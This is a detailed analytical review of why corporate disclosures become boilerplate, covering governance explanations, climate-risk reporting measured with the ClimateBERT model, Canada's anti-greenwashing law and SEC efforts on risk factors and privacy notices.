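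The findings on analysts and shareholders support the idea that explanations improve when someone is likely to read them. An investor with 20% of a company has more reason to study its governance than one with 0.01%. Seidl and colleagues, however, thought that concentrated ownership in Germany reduced the pressure to explain in public. Both could be right if large investors who depend on the annual report demand better explanations, while a controlling family with seats on the board can do without them. The Dutch results don't prove that analysts improved the explanations, because companies with good boards may attract more analysts.

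*'Comply or explain' in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK* (Galle, 2014) analyzed 237 annual accounts for 2005 to 2007. Compliance with corporate governance codes was high, but the explanations for departures were inadequate. Company size and the number of years a country had used comply-or-explain predicted both the level and the quality of compliance.

These results show why the number of departures and the quality of the explanations need separate measures. A country can have few departures and poor explanations, and a law can make companies admit more departures without improving their explanations. Galle's results also weaken the case that the statute explains the difference between Germany and the UK, because the UK had used the comply-or-explain system longest. With only five countries, it is hard to separate the effect of a country's law from the effect of its experience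 with the system.

### Apply and explain

Under an "apply and explain" rule, a company must apply every principle in a code and describe how it does so, not just report that it complied. Explaining therefore no longer means admitting a departure from the code. California's SB 53 similarly makes AI developers describe their approach to each required topic.

The UK uses both systems. Companies must apply the broad principles in its code and explain how they did so, but they may either follow the more detailed provisions or explain why they didn't. Reporting on the principles has had problems too. In 2025 the FRC found that most companies it reviewed gave no insight into what their directors did to promote the company's culture, and that some reports repeated the code's language without showing how the company applied it.

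Mauritius made a clearer switch, from a comply-or-explain code adopted in 2004 to an apply-and-explain code that took effect in July 2017. Companies' statements under the first code were generally brief and uninformative. *Exploring the Quality of Corporate Governance Disclosure* examined 86 annual reports, 47 for 2018–19 and 39 for 2019–20, using three of Shrives and Brennan's characteristics.

To measure specificity, the study checked each report against a list of 97 items, such as the audit committee's membership and attendance. A company's score was the share of expected items that it either disclosed or explained why they didn't apply. The average was 0.59 in both years, and companies ranged from 0.19 to 0.80. In 2019–20 only about 54% put all their explanations in a governance report, while 38% scattered them through the annual report. In 2018–19 more than half did not organize their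 explanations under the code's eight principles, which made it harder to see whether they had covered every principle.

Some companies did give real explanations. Lux Island Resorts, a hotel company, reported that it had only one executive director because it had recently separated from its management company, and that it was considering appointing a second. But the study concludes that the promised benefits of apply and explain had not yet appeared in Mauritius.

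That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence. The study did not score reports from before the switch in the same way, so quality could have risen from an even lower level. The list of 97 items also measures coverage more than specificity, since a company could earn most of the points with short factual entries. Still, the wide range of scores shows that not all companies explained themselves well, even though all were required to. Financial companies scored highest, which the study attributes to their additional regulatory requirements, but differences between industries were statistically significant only in the first year.

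## Climate-risk disclosures

Many companies published climate pledges and risk assessments years before any law required them to, and readers complained that these were vague too. These voluntary disclosures therefore help show how much vagueness appears without a mandate. They are a weaker test of content liability, because most of the research uses annual reports, and a company can be sued over a false statement in its annual report even if it volunteered the statement.

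### The Task Force's four categories

These disclosures usually follow the structure set out by the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set up the TCFD in 2015. The TCFD's voluntary recommendations, published in 2017, divide climate reporting into four categories. The table illustrates these categories with sentences from an imaginary cement maker.

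| Category | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Who oversees climate risk | "The board's risk committee discusses climate change twice a year." |
| Risk management | How the company finds and handles risks | "Plant managers report climate risks to head office every quarter." |
| Strategy | What climate change could do to the business | "A carbon price of $100 a ton would cut our annual profit by $40 million." |
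| Metrics and targets | Measurements and goals | "We emitted 2.1 million tons last year and aim for 1.5 million by 2030." |

Governance and risk management mostly concern structures and procedures. The cement maker could truthfully publish its first two sentences whether a carbon price would cost it $40 million a year or nothing. In a summary of their paper *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* on the blog of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold argue that investors can't assess a company's climate risks without the other two categories.

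### How ClimateBERT learned to read climate text

To measure how much companies reported in each category, Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained a language model, ClimateBERT, to find and sort climate-related information. They used more than 17,000 hand-labeled sentences about climate risk and more than 300,000 ordinary sentences from annual reports.

Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *ClimateBert*, describe a version that they released to the public. They built it in three stages:

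1. They started with DistilRoBERTa, a small model that had already learned general English.
2. They hid random words in about 2 million paragraphs on climate and trained the model to guess them. Half the paragraphs came from news articles and the rest from research abstracts and company reports. Given "The plant will cut its carbon ___ by a third", the model should learn to expect "emissions".
3. They trained it on labeled examples of each task. For one task, at least four experts had marked whether each paragraph from a company report was about climate.

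The second stage cut the model's error in guessing hidden words by 48%, but it improved performance on the tasks much less. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best score for recognizing climate paragraphs rose from 0.986 to 0.991. For deciding whether a paragraph described a risk, an opportunity or neither, it rose from 0.825 to 0.838. The model is very good at finding climate text but less reliable at interpreting it, and judging specificity requires interpretation.

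### What the Task Force's supporters reported

Bingler, Kraus and Leippold applied their model to six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that publicly supported the Task Force, using reports from before 2017 as a baseline. Between 2017 and 2020 the amount of climate information rose by only about 1.9 percentage points, and most of the increase was in governance and risk management. Companies outside the energy and utility sectors said little about strategy or about metrics and targets. The researchers concluded that many supporters may simply have rearranged information they already published.

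The Task Force had estimated a larger increase, of 6.0 percentage points, using a different measure. It checked whether each company, supporter or not, disclosed a given item, whereas ClimateBERT measured how much of the annual report dealt with these subjects. If a company expanded one sentence about its emissions into a page, only the ClimateBERT figure would rise.

The sample contained only supporters, so it can't show what they would have written without the Task Force. Among US companies, supporters expanded their climate disclosure more than non-supporters after 2017, except on metrics and targets. Support may therefore have had more effect than "cheap talk" implies, but not on the numbers outsiders can most easily check.

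Fear of liability could explain this selectiveness, but so could convenience or a wish to keep information from competitors. The study does not separate these motives.

### The cheap-talk index

A company can fill all four categories and still make vague promises. Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, measure this with an index:

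- cheap-talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

Commitments here include reported actions as well as promises. "We are committed to a greener future" is non-specific, while "We will cut emissions from our kilns by 30% by 2030" is specific. If 12 of the 20 commitments in the cement maker's annual report are non-specific, its index is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.60.

| What the company does next | Index |
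|---|---|
| Adds 10 vague pledges | 22 ÷ 30 = 0.73 |
| Deletes the 12 vague pledges | 0 ÷ 8 = 0 |
| Deletes every commitment | 0 ÷ 0, so no score |

As with the specificity score for privacy policies, adding vague text worsens the result even if every specific commitment remains. The index also does not measure ambition, so a promise to cut emissions by 1% by 2060 counts as specific.

The researchers calculated the index for 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from large companies in the MSCI World stock index. According to their summary, climate commitments increased by nearly 20% over the decade, and non-specific commitments increased by almost 80% relative to specific ones. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%.

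Liability alone is a poor explanation for this growth. A company that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would have made fewer climate pledges, since none were required. Companies more likely wanted credit for caring about the climate and found that vague pledges earned some of it. Liability may still have influenced whether they made vague or precise pledges. Companies may also have imitated each other. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), which uses language models to rate the climate reporting of 828 US-listed companies, treats copying and symbolic reporting as common reasons these reports lose value.

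### Which initiatives went with clearer pledges

Three initiatives tried to improve companies' climate promises in different ways. The Task Force let companies signal good intentions by endorsing its recommendations. The Science Based Targets initiative independently verified companies' targets. In Climate Action 100+, investors chose companies and pressed them to do more. The table uses results from Bingler and colleagues' slides on the research. Differences are in percentage points, and the ranges cover results with and without adjustment for companies' finances.

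| Initiative | Difference in the cheap-talk index |
|---|---|
| Support for the Task Force | 3.5 to 3.9 points higher |
| Science-based target | No clear difference |
| Climate Action 100+ | 3.6 to 6.3 points lower |

The Task Force result is less certain than it looks. For 2017 to 2020, when the recommendations existed, the gap was smaller, at 2.1 to 2.5 points, and no longer significant at the 5% level. It is safer to conclude that endorsing the recommendations did not make pledges more specific, rather than that it made them vaguer.

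The result for Climate Action 100+ was more consistent. It held when the researchers used the previous year's list of targeted companies, so it probably isn't only due to investors picking companies that had just improved their reports. But these investors concentrated on large emitters, which also attract more journalists, activists and lawsuits. Any of these could have made the companies write more carefully. If lawsuits did, the result would count against the idea that liability makes text vague.

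The comparison adjusts for each company's country, so lasting differences between national laws can't explain the result. The Dutch governance statements were more informative at companies with more analysts, and these reports likewise seem to have been better where someone was likely to object to a bad one.

### Emissions and reputation

Companies divide their greenhouse gas emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers sources they own or control, such as a kiln. Scope 2 covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling they buy. Scope 3 covers everything else, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of the products.

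Over the whole decade, Bingler and colleagues found no clear link between cheap talk and growth in emissions. From 2017 to 2020, however, companies with more cheap talk had larger increases in total emissions. For Scopes 1 and 2 alone, the link was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. The stronger result therefore depends on Scope 3, which companies often have to estimate from industry averages.

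Companies with more bad environmental news also had more cheap talk, perhaps because they wanted to repair their reputations. More cheap talk in one year also predicted more bad news in the next, though this link was weak outside 2017 to 2020. A company with serious environmental problems might well have both more bad news and more vague pledges, so the pledges may not have caused the bad news.

Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues (2024), in *Do firms walk the climate talk?*, found that managers' discretionary talk about climate on earnings calls predicted later reductions in their companies' carbon dioxide emissions. They examined calls at 4,921 companies from 2002 to 2024 and treated climate talk as discretionary when it exceeded the amount expected from a company's characteristics. The two studies can both be right, because this one measured how much managers talked and the other measured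 how many of their commitments lacked detail.

### What changed under mandates

Bingler, Kraus and Leippold thought a mandate might solve the problem they had found. France had required detailed climate-risk reports from large financial institutions since 2016. By 2020, climate disclosure was much higher in France than in the rest of their sample, and a larger share of it covered two categories, "strategy" and "metrics and targets". This suggests that a content requirement can get companies to cover subjects they would otherwise avoid. But the analysis compares one country with others, and it measured how much companies wrote rather than how specific they were.

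After the cheap-talk study with Webersinke, they were more doubtful, writing that neither voluntary nor mandatory reports based on the Task Force's recommendations would be accurate enough for investors without more standardization and guidance. Their data ended in 2020, before most mandates began, so their claim about mandatory reports was closer to a prediction than a finding. The UK, for example, did not require such reports from its publicly quoted companies and large private ones until April 2022.

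The evidence is stronger that requiring companies to report emissions figures changes their conduct. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) describes a ruling in which the court credited studies showing that mandatory reporting of Scope 1 and 2 emissions cut them by about 7% to 8%. These studies provide little evidence about boilerplate, however, because a company that must state its emissions in tons has few opportunities to use generic language.

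### US and European rules in late 2026

The ruling concerned two California laws, SB 253 and SB 261, neither of which is connected to the state's AI law, SB 53. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. FBT Gibbons describes this report as "broadly aligned" with the Task Force's categories.

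Business groups argued that both laws violated the First Amendment by compelling companies to speak. On November 9, 2026, the day before companies' first reports were due, a divided Ninth Circuit panel let California continue to require Scope 1 and 2 figures. The panel held that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261, which was already on hold, were probably unconstitutional.

Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains the difference between emissions figures and the climate-risk reports that SB 261 would require. Scope 1 and 2 figures are facts about a company's own operations, while Scope 3 figures depend on estimates or on data that other companies hold. SB 261 would make companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and judge how climate change should affect their plans. The court considered those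 predictions to be opinions on a contested political subject. If this reasoning survives, California can require companies to report their emissions but not to describe their climate risks, and those descriptions are the part most likely to become boilerplate.

The ruling is preliminary. A lower court must still decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the Scope 3 requirement. If it can't, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could fall too.

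The federal rule never provided a comparison of disclosures before and after a mandate. In 2024 the SEC adopted requirements on governance, strategy, risk management, targets and emissions, in a structure close to the Task Force's, and opponents sued. According to Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026), an appeals court suspended the case in September 2025 until the SEC either reconsidered the rules or defended them again. On May 29, 2026 the SEC proposed to withdraw them, calling them "overly burdensome and costly". It invited comments until August 3, and the withdrawal was still a proposal in late 2026.

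According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, withdrawing the rules would reduce companies' exposure to lawsuits, because the rules would have brought detailed climate disclosures under the securities laws. However, Cooley's *SEC Proposes to Rescind 2024 Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) notes that older rules, including the one on risk factors, still require companies to disclose material climate risks. Climate text in US annual reports will therefore remain subject to the same broad requirements that have produced many generic warnings.

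The EU has gone further than the United States in requiring climate-risk disclosures. Its detailed common standards first applied to some large companies' reports for 2024. In December 2025, however, EU negotiators agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in revenue.

### Canadian oil sands companies remove their claims

The Pathways Alliance is a group of Canada's six largest oil sands companies. They had promised to reach net-zero emissions from oil sands production by 2050 and were planning a large carbon capture project in Alberta. CTV News' *Pathways oilsands group removes website content over anti-greenwashing rules* reports that the group had spent millions of dollars on advertising to persuade Canadians that the industry was helping to fight climate change.

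In June 2024 Canada's Parliament passed Bill C-59, which tightened the Competition Act's rules on deceptive marketing. A company that claimed its business or activities benefited the environment had to support the claim with adequate evidence, using an "internationally recognized methodology". From June 2025, private parties such as environmental groups could also bring cases before the Competition Tribunal.

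Before the vote, the Pathways Alliance had objected that the bill would stop companies from talking about their environmental performance and plans. The Canada Climate Law Initiative (2024) reports that the chair of the Senate's banking committee asked the Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, to respond. The bill passed without amendments on June 19.

The Alliance then took down its social media posts, other public communications, and everything on its website except a notice. DeSmog's *Pathways Alliance Website Scrubbed Ahead of New Greenwashing Law* found that a video advertisement had also disappeared from YouTube. Another major oil and gas industry group changed its website.

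In its notice, the Pathways Alliance (2024) blamed the removal on "significant uncertainty" about how the law would work. It said the removal was "not related to our belief in the truth and accuracy" of its environmental communications, and asked the Competition Bureau for guidance.

DeSmog, which is critical of the industry, called the Alliance a lobby and its website "scrubbed". One objection to the Alliance's account is that a company with good evidence for a claim should be able to produce it. But the Alliance's complaint was also reasonable, because a company can have good evidence and still not know which methodology a tribunal will recognize, especially for a carbon capture project that nobody has built yet. The Alliance deleted its entire website, so readers lost all of its claims and can't tell which lacked evidence and which lacked only an approved method.

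Canada's new rule also made vagueness a weaker defense than it is under the US rule against deceptive privacy promises. A company had to support its claim before making it, and "we are helping to fight climate change" may be harder to support than a figure for one plant's emissions. If both vague and precise claims are risky, the company's safest choice is to say nothing.

The Alliance could stay silent about its climate plans because no law required it to have a website about them. The Canadian case is good evidence that companies withdraw voluntary text when they expect liability, but it can't show whether companies required to publish would have made their claims vaguer or collected better evidence for them.

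The companies also reacted to feared rather than actual enforcement. They removed their claims a year before private cases became possible, and according to Norton Rose Fulbright, nobody had brought one by late 2025.

The government changed course anyway. In November 2025 it said the provisions had "created investment uncertainty" and had in some cases "slowed or reversed efforts to protect the environment" (quoted in BD&P's *Budget 2025*). In March 2026 Parliament dropped the requirement for an internationally recognized methodology and ended private cases under the provision on business activities, according to MLT Aikins' *Federal government narrows scope of the Competition Act’s anti-greenwashing provisions* and Osler. Companies must still have adequate evidence for their environmental claims, and private parties can still challenge claims about products or bring cases under the general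 ban on misleading statements.

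## What regulators have tried against boilerplate

Canada tried to improve environmental claims by making companies liable for weak ones, and the Pathways Alliance responded by emptying its website. US regulators have more often tried to change the text directly, by telling companies to write plainly, criticizing individual filings, setting rules on length and layout, and designing a form for banks to fill in. In 2026 the SEC was moving toward giving fewer instructions to fewer companies.

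### Plain English

The SEC's plain-English rule took effect in October 1998. It applies to the cover page, summary and risk factors of a prospectus, the document that describes securities to potential investors. In those parts a company must use short sentences, everyday words and the active voice. It must avoid legal jargon and multiple negatives, and put complex material in tables or bullet points where possible. For the rest of the prospectus, the SEC warned companies against vague boilerplate. It also published a handbook on writing in plain English. When the SEC made risk factors compulsory in annual reports in 2005, it required plain English there too.

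Suppose a manufacturer's lawyer has drafted this warning:

> There can be no assurance that modifications to applicable trade regulations will not adversely affect the Company's results of operations.

Someone who follows the rule might change it to:

> New tariffs could hurt our profits.

The new sentence is in plain English and much easier to read, but it still isn't specific. It names no product, country or amount, and almost any manufacturer could use it. Even so, it would score better on measures that count boilerplate phrases, because it no longer contains "there can be no assurance".

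Loughran and McDonald tested the SEC's plain English rule in *Regulation and Financial Disclosure* (2014). They scored companies' writing on features that the SEC's guidance singles out, including sentence length, word length, passive verbs, legal jargon and personal pronouns. Scores improved after 1998, even in annual reports, which the rule did not yet cover. That suggests the SEC's campaign changed lawyers' habits more widely than the rule required. But the rule applied to every company that issued a prospectus, so the study had no natural comparison group. Companies could also raise their scores simply by removing the faults on the SEC's list.

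The improvement has been limited. In Marwaha's sample of annual reports for 2009 to 2018, the average sentence in the risk section had 34 words, while plain-English standards recommend no more than 20. Kingsley and Jaconi's *Limited Risk Disclosure Updates Despite Political and Economic Volatility* still criticizes "exceedingly lengthy" sentences in reports filed up to May 2025.

Differences in enforcement may explain part of this. A company generally can't complete a public offering until the SEC declares its registration statement effective, and the SEC can refuse to speed up that step if the company has made no genuine effort to write plainly. Companies that want to raise money quickly therefore have a good reason to do so. An annual report doesn't require this step, so the SEC can object only after the company has published it.

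### Letters from SEC staff

SEC staff usually raise those objections in comment letters. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the SEC to review each listed company's filings at least once every three years. If staff think a disclosure is inadequate, they write to the company, which usually has ten business days to reply. The company can defend its text, amend the filing or promise to change the next one, and the correspondence continues until staff have no more comments. The SEC publishes the letters and the company's replies no sooner than 20 business days after the review ends.

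A reviewer who reads "The loss of a key supplier could harm our business" might ask how much the company buys from that supplier and when the contract expires. A general rule against boilerplate leaves the company to decide whether its text is too generic. A reviewer's letter makes generic text harder to defend, because it concerns a particular sentence and the company has to give an answer that will eventually be public.

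Only about one in twenty annual reports receives such a letter about its risk factors, but the letters could have a wider effect if other companies read them. Brown, Tian and Tucker tested this in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure* (2018). They asked whether companies that had received no letter about their risk factors revised their text more after the SEC had commented on the risk factors of the industry's leader, a close rival or many of their peers.

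After SEC staff sent an industry leader a letter about its disclosures, its rivals changed theirs, and their new text was also more specific to the company. This is some of the best evidence that a regulator can reduce boilerplate, because it compares companies that had more reason to expect criticism with companies that had less. But if a new danger threatens a whole industry, SEC staff may ask the leader about it in the same months that its rivals start to write about it, and the rivals might have done so without any letter.

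Companies seem to learn less useful lessons from court rulings than from regulators' letters. When a regulator's letter criticizes a company's disclosure, its rivals can see which text failed, but they have to write something better themselves. If a court rules in the company's favor, they can copy its text, and Cazier, McMullin and Treu found that they often did.

Comment letters may also help investors. In *Regulatory Oversight of Financial Reporting* (2017), Johnston and Petacchi found that after SEC reviews, the part of the bid-ask spread that reflects some traders knowing more than others shrank, and share prices responded more strongly to earnings. They studied letters on all subjects, many of them about accounting, so their results don't show that better risk factors caused the improvement. The SEC also doesn't choose companies at random, and if it tends to write to those with unusually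 poor disclosures, some would probably have improved anyway.

Regulators' letters do little to shorten disclosures, since reviewers mostly ask companies to add information and rarely tell them to remove a risk. Review also costs money, and German companies' privacy policies maintained their quality better where the data protection authority had a larger budget. A regulator that can read only a few documents a year has to rely on other companies noticing its reviews.

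### The 15-page rule

In 2020 the SEC tried to shorten and tidy the risk section itself. It made three changes, which Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi, in *SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis*, set out alongside the wording of the rule:

- Companies must describe their "material" risks, where the old rule had asked for the "most significant" ones.
- They must group related risks under headings. The rule discourages risks that could apply to any company, but a company that includes them must put them at the end under "General Risk Factors".
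- If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report.

The summary was meant partly as a nuisance. A company with 16 pages could avoid writing one by cutting a page.

Kingsley, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Jaconi, of the University of Southern California, and their team have counted the pages in S&P 500 companies' disclosures since the rule took effect that November. The figures up to the third year cover 440 companies, and those for the fourth and fifth years cover 427.

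| Annual report | Average length of risk section | Companies with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | About 12 pages | Not required |
| First year | About 13 | 22% |
| Second year | About 13.5 | 24% |
| Third year | About 13.5 | 24% |
| Fourth year | Nearly 14 | 25% |
| Fifth year | About 14.3 | 28% |

The share of companies with a summary rose, which suggests that not many cut their sections to avoid writing one. The average number of risks rose only slightly, from just over 31 to 32, so companies mostly wrote more about each one. Some summaries ran to two and a half pages, longer than the rule allows.

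Technology companies wrote even more. *Has the Risk Factors Section Become Shorter?* (Lynn, 2021) summarizes a report by the law firm Wilson Sonsini on the 150 largest public companies in Silicon Valley. These companies' average risk section grew from about 21 pages to 23.7 in the first year, and 71% of the sections exceeded 15 pages. In the same report, the S&P 500 average rose from 16.4 to 17.4 pages, well above the Deloitte team's count for about the same period. Both teams found that risk sections grew, but they may have converted electronic filings into pages differently, since page length depends on font and margins.

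The page counts show that the rule failed to reverse the growth of risk sections, but this evidence doesn't prove that the rule made them longer. Kingsley and colleagues attribute part of the early growth to new risk factors about Covid-19 and climate change, and without the rule the sections might have grown faster. A better test would compare companies whose risk sections were just over 15 pages in 2019 with companies whose sections were just under.

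The new headings did not help readers much either. Companies used five headings on average, and these were often as broad as "business" or "operational". In the fifth year, 75 companies put at least 20 risks under a single heading, and one heading covered 54 risks. Nearly a third of the companies used the heading "General Risk Factors" in each of the five years, typically for about five risks, such as natural disasters, economic conditions, and the loss of key staff.

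Kingsley and Jaconi describe using that heading as contrary to the SEC's advice. That is a little harsh, because although the SEC advised companies to leave generic risks out, a company that keeps them is supposed to label them. Using the label may even be more honest. A company that hopes to rely on a warning in court has a reason not to put it under that heading, since doing so amounts to admitting that the warning could apply to any company. Some companies without the heading may therefore have just as many generic risks, spread through the rest of the section.

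Neither team measured specificity across the whole section, but Kingsley and colleagues did look closely at cybersecurity disclosures. In the third year, all 440 companies warned about cybersecurity, but only 47 described particular incidents they had experienced, and more than half didn't say whether they had ever had a material incident.

### Quarterly updates after the April 2025 tariffs

Companies must also update their risk factors in quarterly reports if there has been a material change. President Trump's tariff announcement on April 2, 2025 was a good test of this duty because it affected many large companies at once. Kingsley and Jaconi read the first quarterly report that each of the 427 companies in their sample filed after that date.

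Only 94 companies had updated their risk factors, and 81 of those mentioned trade policy. Thirty reprinted the whole section with amendments. The other 64 added between one and seven risks, usually one. The remaining 333 companies, or 78%, reported no changes. About two-thirds of these said there had been no material change, about a fifth only referred to their earlier reports, and 8% had no risk-factor section at all.

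Some of those companies had probably done nothing wrong. A domestic electricity company may not have cared much about tariffs, and a company that filed its annual report in late February could already have described the trade policies it expected. But companies with generic warnings also have less need to update them. "Changes in trade policy could harm our business" was as true on April 3 as on April 1. A company that had written "We pay a 10% tariff on the motors we import from Vietnam" would have had to change its sentence when the rate changed. Kingsley and Jaconi did not compare these companies' earlier warnings with what later happened to them, so we can't tell from their count how many updates were missing.

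Since the Ninth Circuit ruled against Alphabet, companies that report "no material changes" face some legal risk if a danger they disclosed has already occurred. Most large companies still did not revise their text.

### A privacy notice with boxes to fill in

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires banks and other financial companies in the United States to send customers privacy notices explaining how they share personal information, and to let customers opt out of some kinds of sharing. The first rules, issued in 2000, included sample clauses. A company that used the clauses accurately was protected from claims that its notice was inadequate, so regulators had in effect written the boilerplate themselves. Many customers found the notices that followed hard to understand.

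Several agencies then hired the design firm Kleimann Communication Group to develop a better notice by repeatedly interviewing consumers and revising the draft. In 2006 Congress told eight agencies to produce a model form. *Consumer Comprehension of Financial Privacy Notices* (Levy and Hastak, 2008) tested four versions of a notice on about 1,000 shoppers. The version that used a table worked best overall, ahead of one that gave similar information in prose, one that resembled the notices then in use and one that consisted of the official sample clauses.

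The agencies issued the final two-page form in late 2009. Its most important part is a table with seven reasons for sharing information, and the bank answers the same two questions about each. This is how an imaginary bank might complete it, with the reasons slightly shortened:

| Reason for sharing | Does Elm Bank share? | Can you limit this sharing? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday business, such as processing payments | Yes | No |
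| The bank's own marketing | Yes | No |
| Joint marketing with other financial companies | No | We don't share |
| Affiliates' everyday business, using your transactions | Yes | No |
| Affiliates' everyday business, using your creditworthiness | Yes | Yes |
| Marketing by affiliates | Yes | Yes |
| Marketing by unrelated companies | Yes | No |

The last row shows a violation, because the law requires the bank to let customers opt out of sharing with unrelated companies for marketing. A lawyer might take an hour to find the same fact in a ten-page policy, but a computer can find it in thousands of notices that use the form.

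*A Large-Scale Evaluation of U.S. Financial Institutions' Standardized Privacy Notices* (Cranor, Leon and Ur, 2016) used a program to collect and read 6,191 completed forms. Data-sharing practices varied a lot, even among institutions of the same type, so a customer who compared notices could find a bank that shared less. Larger institutions shared more. The study also found institutions that did not offer an opt-out where the law required one, and others that contradicted themselves in their answers.

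Those results show that a standard form makes the few answers that differ between banks easy to find and compare. Nearly every word is identical from one bank to the next, so the form would score very badly on any measure of shared wording. Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues also found that notices on the form were less vague than policies companies had drafted freely.

The answers are also the kind of statement that fear of liability should discourage, since one sale of data can prove a "No" false. Financial companies still adopted the voluntary form widely. A company that uses the form correctly knows that its notice meets the legal requirements on content and layout, though it gets no protection for a false answer. As with cautionary language under the 1995 Act, companies wrote something more useful when the law gave them protection in return.

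But a form can record only what its designers thought to ask. A bank answers "Yes" whether it gives data to one insurer or to 300 brokers. Companies choose the types of information they collect from a fixed list, and the form says only that the information "can include" these types, so customers see examples rather than a full account. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found in its report *Consumer Privacy* that the form gave consumers only limited information about what banks collect and share, and recommended updating it. Data sharing had changed a good deal in the decade since the form was designed.

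For the same reasons, a form would suit risk factors badly. A bank can share a customer's address in a limited number of ways, and it can answer yes or no for each. But a company's greatest risk may be one that no other company faces, such as having its only factory on an earthquake fault, and no regulator could have listed that in advance.

### The SEC's plans in 2026

Paul Atkins, now the SEC's chairman, was a commissioner when the agency extended the risk factor requirement to annual reports in 2005. In a February 2026 speech, *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, he recalled that he and his colleagues had expected two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night" but got "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers". He acknowledged that the 2020 changes had led many companies to keep their long sections and put a summary on top.

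Atkins suggested two possible changes, depending on the purpose of risk factors. If they are meant to inform investors, the SEC or the companies themselves could publish a standard list of general risks for annual reports to refer to, much as the Allen Matkins post on Covid-19 disclosures proposed. If they are mainly a defense against lawsuits, the SEC could create a safe harbor so that companies would not be liable for failing to mention the effects of publicized events that were likely to affect most companies.

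The safe harbor would test whether fear of liability causes boilerplate, but it may be weaker than it sounds. After *Macquarie*, investors already can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission. Companies include generic warnings both to avoid being blamed for silence and to protect their forecasts, since judges may reject warnings that leave out a material risk. Unless the new rule also protected forecasts made without generic warnings, a cautious lawyer would keep the warnings in.

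Neither idea had become a formal proposal by the time of the speech. In May 2026, however, the SEC proposed letting most companies omit risk factors from their annual and quarterly reports. *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would create a single category of companies with lighter duties, including this exemption. A company would belong to it for at least its first five years on the market, and after that until the shares held by outside investors had been worth at least $2 billion for two years in a row.

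Smaller companies can already do this. According to the SEC, the proposal would raise the share of companies with these lighter duties from about 44% to about 81%, but the companies in the new category together account for only 6.5% of the total value of shares held by outside investors. The agency concedes that investors would lose some information, but argues that lower costs would encourage more companies to go public and stay public.

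Low-risk companies wrote little about risk until the SEC required it around 2005, and the safest companies then added the most generic text. Many of those companies would therefore presumably stop publishing it. Companies that fear lawsuits would probably keep publishing warnings, because the warnings would still help protect their forecasts under the safe harbor. The average risk section might then become more informative, though some companies with useful information about their risks would disclose nothing. Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below the $2 billion line, which the 2020 changes did not let them do.

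The same proposal would strengthen comment letters slightly by requiring all companies, not just larger ones, to disclose the substance of any material SEC staff comment that has remained unresolved for long enough. But staff can't ask a company to improve a risk section that it no longer has to write.

Another proposal from May, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), would let companies replace their quarterly reports with half-yearly ones. Companies now update their risk factors in the quarterly reports, so investors could wait longer for new warnings. But at most large companies, the change would not have delayed warnings after the tariff announcement of April 2025.

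### Principles in place of lists

On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed new rules on executive pay, which it described as more "principles-based" (SEC, 2026). Companies would have to disclose whatever is material but would have fewer prescribed items to cover. In the section where companies explain their pay decisions, the rules would drop a list of 15 example topics and require only three topics. Most companies would report on two executives instead of five or more. The threshold for reporting an executive's perks would rise from $10,000 to $150,000, so a company would no longer have to report $100,000 of personal flights if they were its chief executive's only perk.

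The SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026) lists the rules this proposal would amend, and Item 105, which governs risk factors, is not among them. A broader proposal might amend it. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) shows that the SEC had planned one on the "rationalization of disclosure practices" for October, and Hunton's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* named risk factors as a possible topic. The SEC does not appear to have issued that proposal by early December.

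The case for principles is that lists encourage filler. A company that sees 15 suggested topics may write a paragraph on each, whether or not it has anything to report. But when companies choose their own topics, their disclosures are harder to compare, and they have to judge for themselves what is material. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) advises clients that practice may take years to settle and may differ between industries. The firm adds that SEC comments and liability risk may shift from formatting mistakes to material omissions. Companies worried about omissions can respond by disclosing more.

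The SEC's risk-factor rule is already principles-based, and its results are the main reason to doubt that this approach reduces boilerplate. The rule requires companies to disclose material risks, without prescribing a list, and discourages generic ones. The 2020 changes moved it further in that direction. The resulting sections are still long, and much of their text is generic. Executive pay disclosures may turn out better, because companies will still have to report most of the information in tables of dollar amounts, but the SEC's experience with risk factors gives little reason for confidence in the narrative parts.

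### Which tools have the best evidence

The model privacy form has the strongest evidence behind it. Researchers tested its table format against alternatives before the agencies issued it, and others later checked thousands of completed copies. The form has succeeded only for practices that companies can describe by filling in boxes.

Comment letters come next, with evidence from real filings that they make text more specific. That evidence includes companies that never received a letter, though regulators didn't assign the letters at random. Comment letters are the only one of these tools shown to make free-form risk warnings more specific, so they are more relevant than the form wherever a regulator can't list the right answers in advance. By comparison, the FRC's general criticism and guidance in the UK barely improved companies' explanations.

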